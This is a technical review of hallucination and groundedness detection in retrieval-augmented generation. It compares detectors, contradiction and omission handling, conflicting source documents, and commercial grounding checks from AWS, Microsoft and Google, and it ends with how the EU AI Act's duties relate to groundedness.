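A word can depend heavily on the documents and still misstate them. The *RAGTruth* answer about ultrasound scans wrongly attaches the numbers 20 and 32 to "the best pictures", yet removing the passage would make those numbers much less probable. Bouke acknowledges that an unsupported sentence on the same topic as the documents can also become less probable without them and so escape detection. *Detecting Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Semantic-level Internal Reasoning Graph* (2026) gives an example of a fragment attributed to the passage that was supposed to support it, when the model had drawn on two others.

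A correct word may also be predictable without the documents. If a passage gives Paris as the capital of France, an answer that repeats this is grounded, but "Paris" would be almost as probable without the passage, so GASP would tend to flag it. This may explain its weak result on RAGBench, a collection with many short factual answers, where even the trained version had an AUROC of only 0.634. RAGBench's contexts are also longer, and Bouke had to cut about a quarter of the cases to fit.

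Gonehal, Wen and Novey describe the same ambiguity in *The Hallucination Dependence Index*. In medical applications, a high share of supported claims does not show whether the model used the evidence or its training already matched it. Comparing answers with and without the evidence can help distinguish the two cases. Groundedness, however, depends only on the relation between the statement and the documents, not on how the model arrived at the statement.

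Contradictions are another test, because a sentence that reverses a rule is closely related to the passage that states it. GASP's trained version detected evident conflicts about as well as baseless information, with AUROCs of 0.777 and 0.770. This is probably because its main measurement can be positive or negative. A document can make a contradictory word less probable, as with "not" in the earlier table, which gives a negative gap. Bouke suggests using the sign to separate sentences that rely on a passage, which become less probable when it is removed, from sentences that contradict it, which can become more probable.

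LUMINA's context score, *E*, measures how much the documents shift the model's prediction, but not in which direction. If the policy shifts the prediction strongly towards "required", *E* is high even when the answer's next word is "not", and a high *E* counts as a sign of grounding. The knowledge score doesn't compensate, because Yeh and colleagues scale it down when the word in the answer is less probable than the model's top choice. GASP's measurements that ignore direction, which compare the full sets of predictions with and without documents, reached AUROCs of only 0.65 and 0.61, compared with 0.745 for the gap.

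Averaging also hides contradictions. Yeh and colleagues used GPT-5 to classify 50 hallucinated answers that LUMINA missed, and it attributed 64% of the misses to low scores on summaries. When they read such cases themselves, they found summaries that contradicted the source but were mostly grounded, so the many supported words outweighed the error in the average.

### Access to the model, and stand-ins

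The methods differ in what a developer must be able to obtain:

| Method | Needs from a model | Labelled data | Main output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GASP | Token probabilities | None for the basic score | A score and likely source for each sentence |
| ReDeEP | Attention and layer-by-layer states | For tuning | A score for the answer |
| LUMINA | Token probabilities and layer-by-layer states | None | A score for the answer, averaged from tokens |
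| CORTEX | Hidden states and attention | Labelled spans | A score for each token |
| Grounding probe | Hidden states from one layer | Labelled answers | A score for the answer |
| SelfCheckGPT | Several more answers | None | A score for each sentence |

Commercial models usually don't expose their hidden states, so the developer needs an open model as a stand-in. The stand-in can only show whether the documents change its own internal state or raise the probability it assigns to the answer, not what the original model relied on.

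Lacking access to the generator seems to matter little for checks of groundedness. Bouke's scorers, the three models in CORTEX and the observers in *Grounding Probes* were all stand-ins for the generator. Rathmayr and colleagues also trained probes without any answers from one of the six generators, and AUROC changed by no more than about 0.02 when they tested the probes on that generator's answers. In the tests by Yeh and colleagues, Llama2-7B judged Llama3-8B's answers at least as well as Llama3-8B did. None of these results measures the full effect of losing access to the generator, since Rathmayr and colleagues did not train a comparison probe on the generators' own hidden states.

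Parchiev and colleagues left measures of confidence out of their *RAGTruth* comparison because a stand-in model's uncertainty is a poor match for that of the model that wrote the answer. Any capable model can assess how two texts relate, but only the original model's probabilities show how unsure it was.

Using a stand-in also ties the probe to the observer it was trained on, because another model's hidden states have a different layout. When Rathmayr and colleagues accidentally ran an observer at a different numerical precision from the one used in training, AUROC fell by 0.02 to 0.16. Replacing the observer means extracting new hidden states and retraining the probe, which took them less than an hour per model.

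## Why contradictions need to be located, and where location fails

Contradictions are often very short. In the free-trial answer, the word "not" reverses the rule on identity verification, and a wrong dose or date may take up only two characters. A reviewer who knows only that the answer contains an error can easily miss one this short.

Some contradictions contain no wrong word. Kaman (2026) argues in *Hallucination detection in retrieval-augmented language models by Z-number evidence fusion* that the error usually lies in a relation between words. "The fire was extinguished by the crew" is false if somebody else put the fire out, even if every word of it appears in the source. The employment-law answer that Yamada and Arase examined has an error of this kind. Besides containing a made-up figure of "twenty or more" employees for the disability law, it quotes that law's real figure, "four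 to fifteen", exactly but applies it to a second law.

Kaman describes the hallucinations in *RAGTruth* as mostly wrong combinations of right words. The labels don't clearly support this, because baseless information is more common in the corpus than conflict. The description is more plausible for contradictions alone.

### Why similarity scores miss contradictions

A sentence that contradicts its source usually shares its topic and most of its words, so their embeddings are close. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) gives the example of a long sentence about grants, in which additional funding "may be available". Rewording this as "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 to the original, while reversing it to "may not be available" gave a higher similarity of 0.98.

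Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, found the same problem in newer embedding models. For the sentence "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", eight of nine models scored the negation as more similar to the original than a close paraphrase was, and the ninth scored them equally. This example is worse than average. Across a larger set of sentence pairs that people had judged nearly equivalent, the paraphrase scored as closer than the negation in 77% of cases. For pairs judged only roughly equivalent, the result was about even.

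These differences make it hard to choose a threshold. *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025) combined embedding similarity, entailment and word matching in one score, and set the threshold to catch about 95% of hallucinated answers. On 300 *RAGTruth* examples, the detector also flagged 88% of the faithful answers. When the wrong answers were taken from other questions, it flagged none of the faithful ones, because the wrong answers had little to do with the document.

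On HaluEval, GPT-4o-mini as a judge caught 67% of the hallucinated answers and flagged only 7% of the faithful ones. Sinha estimates that similarity scores set to catch the same share of hallucinations would flag about 78% of the faithful answers. These tests cover hallucinations of every type, so they don't measure how much of the difficulty comes from contradictions.

Averaging makes short errors even harder to detect, as LUMINA's misses on summaries showed. If 39 words of a sentence each have a support score of 0.95 and one wrong number scores 0.05, the sentence still averages 0.93.

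### The wrong words and the passage that refutes them

To deal with a contradiction, a reviewer needs to know which words in the answer are wrong and which passage in the context conflicts with them. In the free-trial example, the reviewer can use *s*₁ to verify the flag and correct the answer. If *s*₁ isn't identified, the reviewer has to search the whole policy for it. That takes seconds when the text is four sentences long, but much longer when it is a full contract.

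No retrieved passage contradicts a baseless claim, so a reviewer has to read the whole context to confirm the flag. Kaman therefore suggests comparing a contradicted claim with the passage it contradicts, and checking a baseless claim against outside sources.

Researchers also agree more about contradictions than about unsupported additions. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) includes a prompt for questions with a reference answer. Under that prompt, a detail is a hallucination if the reference explicitly contradicts it, but not if it is correct and merely missing from the reference. Niu and colleagues apply a stricter standard and count both as hallucinations.

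Locating an error exactly matters most when a program will use the answer. Kovács and colleagues point out that one wrong field name or value can change what code does, even if the rest of the answer is correct. Rejecting the whole answer would discard the correct code and leave the developer to find the mistake.

### How well detectors find contradictions

Yu and colleagues tested both parts of the task on RAGTruth-Enhance, which includes the refuting passages for contradictions. They compared their claim checker, RT4CHART, with a single prompt to the same model, GPT-4o mini. The first three columns show how well each method identified answers that contain a contradiction. The last three show how well it located the refuting text, scored by overlapping characters:

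| Method | Contradiction precision | Recall | F1 | Evidence precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 62.9% | 40.9% | 49.6% | 51.1% | 59.1% | 54.8% |
| Single prompt | 42.0% | 27.5% | 33.2% | 36.5% | 34.9% | 35.7% |

RT4CHART does better on every measure, but the evidence scores cover only the contradictions each method had already detected. Multiplying the two recall figures gives an estimate of how much of the refuting text a reviewer would receive across all contradictory answers. This is about 24% for RT4CHART and 10% for the single prompt, assuming the missed answers have similar amounts of evidence.

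RT4CHART's recall was 40.9% on contradictions, far below its 92% on faulty answers of all kinds. It probably flags many contradictory answers but labels the faulty claim as baseless. When that happens, reviewers don't get the passage they need to settle whether the claim is wrong.

Identifying the type of error is also hard for detectors that mark spans. On the full test set of Kovács and colleagues, LettuceDetect-Qwen-2B has a span-F1 of 0.689. If a span counts only when the detector also names the right category (contradiction, unsupported addition or fabricated reference), the score falls to 0.585. With 13 finer subcategories, such as numerical or temporal errors, it falls to 0.468. The amount of text the detector marks and the amount labelled as hallucinated in the test set are the same for all three scores, so the ratios of the scores show that the detector gave about 85% of the correctly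 located text the right category and 68% the right subcategory.

These figures may be too favourable for ordinary RAG, because an LLM inserted many of the test errors to fit a given category. For code, "contradiction" mostly means a conflict with the user's request rather than with a document.

#### Contradicted and invented claims

Kaman's detector, Z-FMN, checks links between related words, such as "fire" and "extinguish". One of its components is an entailment model that compares each sentence with the source. Z-FMN converts the result into three numbers that add up to 1: belief that the source supports the link, disbelief, and uncertainty where the model found no evidence either way. The table shows averages for links from 1,350 *RAGTruth* answers, with disbelief calculated from the other two:

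| Links | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.60 | 0.07 | 0.33 |
| Contradicted | 0.43 | 0.13 | 0.44 |
| Invented | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.57 |

On average, the entailment model found more support for contradicted links than for invented ones, and no more evidence against them. This is probably because it judges whole sentences, and most of a sentence with a small contradiction is correct. These averages give little reason to follow Kaman's recommendation to treat high disbelief as the sign of a contradiction. Low uncertainty works better, separating contradicted from invented links with an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.582 for the entailment model's own probability of contradiction.

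Comparing an answer with other answers from the same model worked better for detecting contradictions than for detecting invented content. SelfCheckGPT, which makes this comparison, had an AUROC of about 0.73 on evident contradictions, compared with 0.67 for checking entailment against the source. On invented content, its AUROC was 0.105 lower than Z-FMN's. The models apparently repeated invented content more consistently than contradictions. This result comes from only three open models, all from 2023.

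#### Subtle conflicts, numbers and negation

Niu and colleagues report that their detectors found more of the evident errors in *RAGTruth* than of the subtle ones, as one would expect.

However, there is very little evidence on subtle conflicts. The question-answering and summarisation parts of the test set contain 1,800 answers, in which Yamada and Arase counted 8,161 characters of evident conflict and only 339 of subtle conflict. Those 339 characters would make about six spans as long as the one in the ultrasound example. Their method's recall was slightly higher on subtle conflicts than on evident ones, but detecting one phrase more or fewer could reverse the order.

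How often a detector misses numerical errors depends on how the errors appear in the text. *When Financial Fine-tuning Fails* (2026) studied language models adapted to finance, so its results apply only indirectly to RAG. An automatic detector missed 1 of 88 overt numerical errors, but 34 of 73 in one class of covert errors and 16 of 35 in another. In the first covert class, 32 of the 34 misses came from a single test condition, in which annotators had objected to bare amounts such as "3.3 billion", so part of the gap may be due to a specific flaw in that detector. The annotators also disagreed more often about covert errors, and the counts exclude the cases they disagreed on.

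LLM judges may find a changed number easier to catch than an unsupported addition. In *JuryProbe* (2026), checking claims against a reference text was the best policy for a panel of judges when numbers or names had been altered. But in a control test, the panel accepted 42 of 300 claims with false additions that were absent from the reference. These were its only errors, since it also accepted all 300 correct claims.

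This fits the results from *ToolHACE*, where an encoder trained on *RAGTruth* detected very few contradictions but improved greatly after training on more suitable examples. Contradictions are therefore hard to detect for methods that treat closeness to the source as support and for detectors trained on few of them, but they are not always the harder type of error.

Negation may remain a weakness even for LLM judges. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) cites earlier findings that LLMs handle negation poorly. Its dataset, NegHalu, consists of existing test examples reworded with negation and relabeled, because adding a "not" can create or remove a contradiction.

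#### A verdict that does not match its evidence

A judge can also find the right passage and still return the wrong verdict. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge checking the false claim that Labor Day cannot honour the contributions of workers. The judge received a sentence stating that the holiday honours those contributions. It marked the sentence as refuting the claim, and its reasoning was that the claim was false, but its verdict was "supported".

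Asking for evidence with each verdict makes such mismatches detectable. The system in this test accepted "supported" only if the judge had marked at least one passage as supporting. It therefore rejected the verdict, but replaced it with "not enough information" instead of "refuted". Of the 34 claims that wrongly ended up with this label, 33 had been given to the judge with all the necessary evidence. The judge had not decided either way on 15 of these, and the validation rules had overturned its verdict on the other 18. On one dataset of real-world claims, the rules lowered accuracy by six percentage points, to 65%. When verdict and evidence don't match, it is therefore better to check the claim again than to conclude that evidence is missing.

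### Objections to marking exact spans

Span boundaries are partly arbitrary, and trained annotators often place them differently. This weakens span-F1 as a measure, but it matters less to a reviewer who also has the refuting passage. In the ultrasound example, a reviewer who reads that the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30 can see the problem whether the highlighting covers "20 and 32 weeks" or the whole phrase. A program that replaces the marked text needs much more precise boundaries.

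A flagged sentence may also be enough for a human reader. Kaman simulated a reviewer who checks the riskiest 20% of links first. The reviewer found 59.7% of the hallucinated links when they were ranked with Z-FMN, and 56.5% when they were ranked by the entailment score of their sentence. The difference is small (95% interval 0.1 to 6.7 points), and part of it comes from Z-FMN's extra evidence rather than its finer units. No people took part, so the simulation doesn't show whether highlighting a link saves reading time.

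Whether this objection holds depends on how long the sentences are. The free-trial answer makes five claims in one sentence, so flagging the sentence is no more precise than flagging the whole answer. When a short sentence makes a single claim, flagging it and showing the refuting passage gives a reviewer nearly as much information as marking the exact span would.

#### Omissions

Omissions are a more serious limitation because the answer contains no words to mark for them. Suppose the answer to the free-trial question is "The trial lasts 14 days, and eligible users may request one extension of seven days." The policy supports every word, but the answer leaves out the identity check that users must pass before activation. A customer who relies on this answer may be unable to start the trial.

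*Blending Human and LLM Expertise to Detect Hallucinations and Omissions* (2026), a study of mental-health chatbots, treats omissions as a separate kind of error. To find one, a checker has to start from the context rather than the answer, extract the conditions that matter to the question, and look for each in the answer. Every useful answer leaves something out, so someone also has to decide which conditions matter.

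Even this reverse check fails if the search component never retrieved the condition. *Companies can build RAG in days* (Sayyad, 2026) gives the example of a technical document with a configuration table followed by a paragraph of exceptions. If the system stores them as separate passages, it may retrieve the table without the exceptions. An answer that follows the table is then grounded and complete relative to the retrieved context, but wrong for some users.

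#### Contradictions that need several sentences

Sometimes no single passage refutes a claim. If an answer states that nobody can use the free trial for more than 14 days, *s*₂ alone appears to support it. A reviewer can see the contradiction only by combining *s*₂ with *s*₃, which allows a seven-day extension, for a total of 21 days. A tool that returns one refuting sentence would show the reviewer the extension but not the 14-day limit it extends.

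Research on combining evidence has mostly studied whether the evidence supports a claim. *InteGround* (2025) tests claims that depend on several pieces of evidence, including cases where some of the evidence is missing or redundant. But its verification methods label claims only as "entailment" or "not entailment", so the results don't show how well the methods detect a contradiction that several passages create together.

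An answer can also contradict itself, as the free-trial answer does about verification. In the mental-health study, an LLM extracts 5 to 15 statements from a response and looks for conflicts among them. A self-contradiction is in two places in the answer, and only the context can show which statement is wrong.

### When the documents disagree

Everything so far assumes the context is consistent, but company documents often aren't. Sayyad lists conflicting and outdated documents among the problems that appear when a company moves from a demonstration to its real data.

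Suppose a search returns both the current policy, with a 14-day trial, and an archived policy with a 30-day trial. One passage entails the answer "14 days" and the other refutes it. The same is true of "30 days". The verdict then depends on the rule for combining evidence:

| Rule | "14 days" | "30 days" | "45 days" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradiction takes priority | Contradicted | Contradicted | Contradicted |
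| Support takes priority | Entailed | Entailed | Contradicted |
| Separate label for conflicts | Conflicting evidence | Conflicting evidence | Contradicted |
| Current document takes priority | Entailed | Contradicted | Contradicted |

If the checker gives contradiction priority over support, it rejects every possible length, so the reviewer can't use the label to tell a correct answer from an invented one. If it gives support priority, it doesn't flag the outdated answer.

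RT4CHART merges its chunk labels using the first rule, so it depends on its full-context check to detect, for instance, that the text describes one policy as archived.

A separate label for conflicting evidence lets the reviewer see that the documents are the problem, but checkers have had great difficulty applying one. AVeriTeC, a collection of real-world claims with evidence from the web, has a label for conflicting evidence or cherry-picking. Pavlíček and colleagues note that in its second shared task, a competition between fact-checking systems, no system scored above 0.1 on this label or on "not enough evidence".

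#### Different kinds of disagreement

Not every disagreement calls for the same answer. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, collected 458 queries with an average of about nine Google results each. Two annotators classified the results for every query, and a third reviewed the labels:

| Relation between the sources | Queries | Expected answer |
|---|---|---|
| No conflict | 161 | Answer directly |
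| Complementary information | 115 | Combine the partial answers |
| Conflicting opinions or research | 115 | Summarise the views neutrally |
| Outdated information | 62 | Use the most recent information |
| Misinformation | 5 | Ignore the inaccurate source |

Sources were incompatible for 182 queries, or 40%. The researchers chose queries likely to produce conflicts, so conflicts are probably less common in ordinary searches.

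Many apparent conflicts disappear with more context. For a question about when Toyota "first came", Google's short snippets gave dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955. In the full articles, the dates referred to different things, such as separate company divisions and the release of the first cars. Cattan and colleagues therefore gave their annotators longer extracts. A claim checker that reads short chunks may likewise mistake two compatible dates for a contradiction.

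A different problem arises when sources disagree, for example about whether fasting benefits people with diabetes. A good answer reports both views. If a claim splitter drops the phrases that say which source holds each view, it produces two opposing claims. Each claim has one passage that supports it and another that contradicts it, so a checker that gives priority to contradiction will reject the balanced answer.

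Language models generally gave accurate and grounded answers, but often not the type of answer that Cattan and colleagues expected. Prompting the models to reason about the possible conflict before answering improved the results substantially. The experiments did not test detectors, but they show that an answer can pass a groundedness check and still handle a disagreement between documents badly.

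Another approach is to remove the conflict before the model answers. *ConflictRAG* (2026) compares its method with several simpler ones. One uses an entailment model to find contradictions between pairs of documents, then answers from a consistent subset. Another answers from only the highest-ranked passage, which avoids conflicts between documents. Both make a later groundedness check easier, but a consistent set of documents can still be out of date.

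Sayyad treats this as a problem of managing data. A company has to decide which document is authoritative and record when a new policy replaces an old one. A checker can prioritize the current policy only if it receives this information along with the text. Dates alone are not enough, because a support ticket may be newer than the official policy without overriding it.

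## Running a check in a live system

A detector returns a score or marked text. The operator of a RAG system decides when to run the check, which results count as failures and what the user sees after a failure. When Microsoft sells its checks as a standalone service, for example, the customer's own program handles all of this.

### One answer from question to action

Suppose the free-trial chatbot runs on Amazon Bedrock, which companies use to access language models through Amazon's cloud business, AWS. A customer asks about the trial, the search component retrieves the four-sentence policy, and the model writes the answer with two correct and three faulty claims. Before the customer sees the answer, Bedrock's check receives it along with the policy and the question.

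According to AWS's *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, the check produces two scores. The grounding score measures how well the source supports the answer, and the relevance score measures how well the answer fits the question. The company sets a minimum for each, from 0 to 0.99. If the minimum is 0.7 and the grounding score is 0.32, the answer fails. Bedrock then replaces the whole answer with a message the company wrote in advance (AWS, *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*), so the customer doesn't see the two correct claims either.

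The company can also set the action to "NONE". Bedrock then reports the result but lets the answer through, and the company's own program can take a different action:

- highlight the doubtful words for the reader
- correct them
- ask the model for a new answer
- tell the customer that the system can't answer
- pass the draft to a support agent.

Bedrock's scores don't show where the error is, so highlighting needs a detector that returns positions.

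### Before, during or after display

Checking the complete answer before displaying it protects the user best, but the user has to wait for the whole answer and then for the check. The check can be quick. Google's takes less than half a second, according to Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG*.

Many chatbots avoid the first wait by streaming, or showing text while the model is still writing. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways to check a stream. In synchronous mode, the default, Bedrock holds back each portion of text until it has scanned it. In asynchronous mode, Bedrock shows the text immediately, scans it in the background and blocks the rest of the answer if it finds a problem. A customer could therefore read that "verification is not required" before the scan finishes.

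Even in synchronous mode, the user may have read most of an answer before the check reaches the error. Niu and colleagues found that hallucinations in question answering and summaries tend to come towards the end.

A company can also check a sample of answers after users have seen them. This can't protect those users, but it adds no delay and leaves time for a slower detector. It can also reveal a rise in errors after a change of model or documents. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* recommends the fast mode of its check for live applications, and a slower mode that explains its verdicts for development and debugging.

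### The checks from Amazon, Microsoft and Google

All three companies still offered their checks in the second half of 2026. AWS's documentation from November covers both the original version and a newer one. Google Cloud's *Agent Search release notes* show that Vertex AI Search was renamed Agent Search in April 2026, with no change in function. Microsoft still advertised both detection and correction in August, although it had labelled detection a "preview" in December 2025. The table's limits for Microsoft come from the company's *What is Azure AI Content Safety?*, which also dates from December 2025.

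| | Amazon Bedrock | Microsoft | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source text | 100,000 characters | 55,000 characters | 200 passages of 10,000 characters each |
| Answer | 5,000 characters | 7,500 characters | 4,096 words and full stops |
| Question | 1,000 characters | At least 3 words | Not used |
| Result | One score for grounding, one for relevance | The unsupported text, with an optional explanation or correction | A score for the answer and for each sentence, with supporting passages |

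Bedrock's original version, the Classic tier, lowers the grounding score for anything the source doesn't state, including reasonable inferences and conversational phrases. It supports English, French and Spanish. The newer Standard tier allows for reasoning and scores differently worded answers more consistently. AWS's *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies* suggests this tier for companies whose strict checks block too many valid answers. The same answer can score differently in the two tiers, so a company that switches has to retest its thresholds.

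Google's check treats each sentence as one claim and accepts it only if the supplied passages support all of it. In one of Google Cloud's examples, an answer correctly names the director of *Titanic*, then says in a second sentence that the film starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet. The check finds no supporting passage for the second sentence, although Winslet was in the film, and the whole answer scores 0.54. The score is roughly the share of claims that are supported, so one serious error in a long answer may barely lower it, as with the RAGAS ratio. The free-trial answer puts all five claims in one sentence, so Google's check would reject them together. The check skips sentences it classifies as needing no evidence, such as "Here is what I found."

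Microsoft's check gives the most specific location because it returns the unsupported text itself. Customers who want explanations must connect a GPT model that they run separately, according to Microsoft's *Quickstart*. The check works reliably only in English.

A check can also fail without any visible sign. In March 2025 a customer reported that Microsoft's check flagged an ungrounded text of 750 characters but passed one of 751, far below the documented limit of 7,500 (J C, 2025, *Groundedness Detection Character Limit Documentation/API Discrepancy*). A Microsoft moderator confirmed the bug in April and gave no date for a fix. A company can notice such failures by regularly sending the check answers of different lengths that contain known errors.

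### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose 5% of a system's answers are wrong, and a detector flags 80% of the wrong answers but also 10% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 answers, it would flag 40 of the 50 wrong ones and 95 of the 950 correct ones. Only 40 of the 135 flagged answers, about 30%, would be wrong.

In general, if *b* is the share of answers that are wrong, *r* the share of wrong answers the detector catches and *f* the share of good answers it flags, then

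share of flags that are right = *br* / (*br* + (1 − *b*)*f*)

The check is still useful in this example because it lowers the error rate from 5% among all answers to 1.2% (10 of 865) among those that pass. But a person who reviews every flag will spend most of that time on correct answers. At 10,000 answers a day and two minutes per review, reviewing the flags takes 45 hours of work a day.

Changing the threshold trades one kind of mistake for the other. The middle row below repeats the example, and the other two use invented rates for a more lenient and a stricter setting:

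| Setting | Wrong answers caught | Good answers flagged | Flags per 1,000 answers | Flags that are right | Wrong answers that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 60% | 4% | 68 | 44% | 20 |
| Middle | 80% | 10% | 135 | 30% | 10 |
| Strict | 96% | 30% | 333 | 14% | 2 |

AWS suggests a high threshold for customer-facing financial applications because they can tolerate fewer errors. This threshold will also block many more good answers than a lower one would.

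The rates in the middle row are realistic. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026), in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on *RAGTruth* five times. The best of the five detectors caught 78.5% of the faulty test answers and flagged 10% of the clean ones. Its precision, the share of flagged answers that were faulty, was 80.8% on a test set where 35% of answers were faulty. If only 5% were faulty, the same two rates would give a precision of 29%. A company can't assume that a detector's precision on a benchmark will hold in its own system. It needs to label a random sample of its own answers, including some that passed, because the flagged answers alone can't show how many errors the detector misses.

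Mulakkayala and colleagues also tested a threshold for single claims. A second model, Qwen-2.5-32B, estimated the probability that the source supported each claim in the flagged answers, and the program flagged claims below a minimum probability. Raising the minimum from 0.10 to 0.90 increased recall from 79% to 91% but lowered precision from 46% to 33%. Some of the apparent false alarms are probably real errors that are missing from the original *RAGTruth* labels.

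### Choosing another answer, or giving none

A system can use a detector to choose between several answers to the same question. In the selection experiment described earlier, Niu and colleagues accepted an answer from Llama-2-7B or Mistral-7B only if their detector marked nothing in it. This cut the hallucination rate by 63.2%, but only 328 of the 450 inputs had such an answer.

Always taking the answer with fewer detected spans, without refusing any input, left about 185 faulty answers. The stricter rule refused 122 inputs and left about 63. The difference matches the number of refusals, so nearly all the withheld answers would have been faulty.

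With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the stricter rule lowered the rate from 9.8% to 4.8%, and 448 of the 450 inputs had an acceptable answer. Refusals are therefore rare with better models when there are two answers to choose from, but generating both takes roughly twice as much computation.

Asking the model to try again until an answer passes is riskier. Suppose a model always gets a question wrong and the detector has an 80% chance of catching each wrong answer, independently of the others. The chance that a wrong answer passes is 20% on one attempt, but 67% within five. Limiting the number of attempts, and refusing to answer if none passes, reduces this risk.

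Parchiev and colleagues tested refusals in SimpleMem, a system that answers questions from records of past conversations. They checked before generation whether the retrieved records were sufficient, and afterwards whether the answer followed them. With GPT-5.4-mini as the judge for both checks, the accuracy of the answers users received rose from 62.4% to 79.3%, while the system declined 35.9% of questions.

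For every 100 questions, correct answers fell from 62 to 51 and wrong answers from 38 to 13. If a refusal counts as neither good nor bad, this is an improvement whenever a wrong answer does at least half as much harm as a correct one does good. That is likely for questions about medicine doses and less likely for questions about restaurants.

### Correcting the answer

Correcting an answer is meant to keep its good parts, but it depends on the same imperfect flags. Mulakkayala and colleagues compared three ways to repair the 916 test answers that their detector had flagged. The first deleted each unsupported claim, the second tried to replace it with text from the source, and the third had a language model rewrite it. The second and third deleted the claim if they found no acceptable substitute.

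In one example, a summary stated that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source supported the prison term but not the date. Deleting the sentence removed both claims, while rewriting it kept the supported one: "She could face 15 years in prison."

Three language models judged the results. The table shows the verdicts of Llama-3.1-70B:

| Repair | Claims kept, replaced or rewritten | Answers still judged to contain a hallucination |
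|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 91.4% |
| Delete | 62.0% | 65.3% |
| Replace with source text | 71.6% | 69.1% |
| Rewrite | 79.3% | 70.5% |

All three judges ranked the methods in this order, but the rates they reported differed widely. Gemma-2-27B still flagged hallucinations in about 95% of the answers after deletion. The ranking is therefore more trustworthy than the percentages. Kept claims are also not always useful. In another example, the program replaced a claim about a restaurant's ambiance with a complaint about its menu.

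The repair programs also edited 83.5% of the 176 flagged answers that annotators had labelled clean. Nobody measured whether the repaired answers were still complete or helpful.

#### A cardiology test with human review

Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) had people review the flags raised by the system they describe in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines*. GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions about heart disease from memory. GPT-4.1-mini then compared each claim with passages from European treatment guidelines, and the system rewrote the claims it judged refuted. In ordinary RAG, by contrast, the model sees the passages before it answers.

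Of the 606 claims flagged on the first pass, 284 were real hallucinations and 235 were mistakes by the checker. The other 87 differed from the guideline because they followed another source or a different version of the guideline. A strict groundedness check might be right to flag those too, which would raise precision from 47% to at most 61%.

The final answers still contained 76 flagged claims, of which 27 were correct and 49 were wrong. Correction had introduced 17 of those 49 errors. Masimov and colleagues report that the process still cut genuine errors roughly tenfold, to 1.7%, but this figure appears to count only claims that the checker was still flagging at the end. In a blind review of 100 claims that the checker had accepted, a doctor's verdicts implied that about 3.2% were wrong (95% interval 0.7% to 6.7%), so the true error rate is probably higher.

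A single run of the check detected between 36% and 41% of the true hallucinations, while three runs combined detected between 71% and 80%. Extra runs cost little, since the whole project cost $51.82 for 1,920 runs, or less than three cents each. But combining the flags from several runs also combines their false alarms.

#### Correcting towards an old document

Microsoft's correction feature rewrites unsupported text to match the source documents. Microsoft says this improves agreement with those documents but does not guarantee accuracy, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool*.

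In one of Microsoft's examples of its correction feature, a customer asks for the current interest rate, and the model answers 5%. The source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%", so the feature changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%." If the rate has risen to 5% since then, the correction has replaced a true answer with an outdated one. It has also dropped the date, which could have warned the customer that the figure might be old. Microsoft advises companies in finance to use only the most recent and reliable sources.

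### What passes the check and is still wrong

An answer can follow the documents and still not address the question. In an example from AWS, a bank's customer asks about checking account fees, and the system replies with the late-payment fee for a credit card. That fee is in the source, so the answer is grounded. Bedrock's relevance score is meant to catch such cases, but Bedrock checks longer answers in portions and counts the whole answer as relevant if any portion is. Google's check can't detect this because it never receives the question.

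The system should decline to answer if the retrieved passages don't contain the answer, and detectors seem to be fairly good at identifying these cases. On SQuAD 2.0, the fine-tuned Qwen3-4B judge from Parchiev and colleagues had an AUROC of 95.7 for deciding whether a passage contained the answer, compared with 87.0 for detecting hallucinated answers.

Neither kind of check can detect that a better document exists. If the search component returns only the archived policy with a 30-day trial, the reply "30 days" passes both checks, although the current trial lasts 14 days.

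## Why regulated businesses require answers to follow supplied documents

The rules regulators enforce rarely mention groundedness. They require accurate information, records and human oversight, and a business can infer from those duties that its chatbot should follow approved documents. A business may also have to pay if it misleads a customer, so it has another reason to keep answers consistent with its published terms. An explicit requirement to follow supplied documents usually comes from the business itself, in an internal policy or a supplier contract.

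### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act reserves many of its most detailed duties for systems that it classes as high-risk. These include AI used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A system that helps a bank assess loan applicants would probably qualify, while the free-trial chatbot probably would not. Four articles come closest to a groundedness requirement:

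| Article | Duty for high-risk systems | What a groundedness check could contribute |
|---|---|---|
| 12, logging | Automatic records of events over the system's lifetime | A record of each flag and the passage behind it |
| 13, transparency | Enough information for the organisation using the system to interpret its output | Source passages beside the answer |
| 14, human oversight | People who understand the system's limits and can override it | A marked span for the reviewer to check |
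| 15, accuracy | An appropriate level of accuracy, declared in the instructions | A measured rate of unsupported claims |

The right-hand column is an inference, since none of these articles mentions agreement with source documents. Article 12 requires logs of remote biometric identification to record the reference database that the system searched, but there is no equivalent requirement for written answers.

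The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to declare a system's accuracy and the "relevant accuracy metrics", but leaves the choice of metric open. A provider could declare the share of answers that its documents support, but a regulator examining a credit system would probably care more about whether its assessments were right. The Commission must also encourage benchmarks and measurement methods, so a standard measure of groundedness could still emerge.

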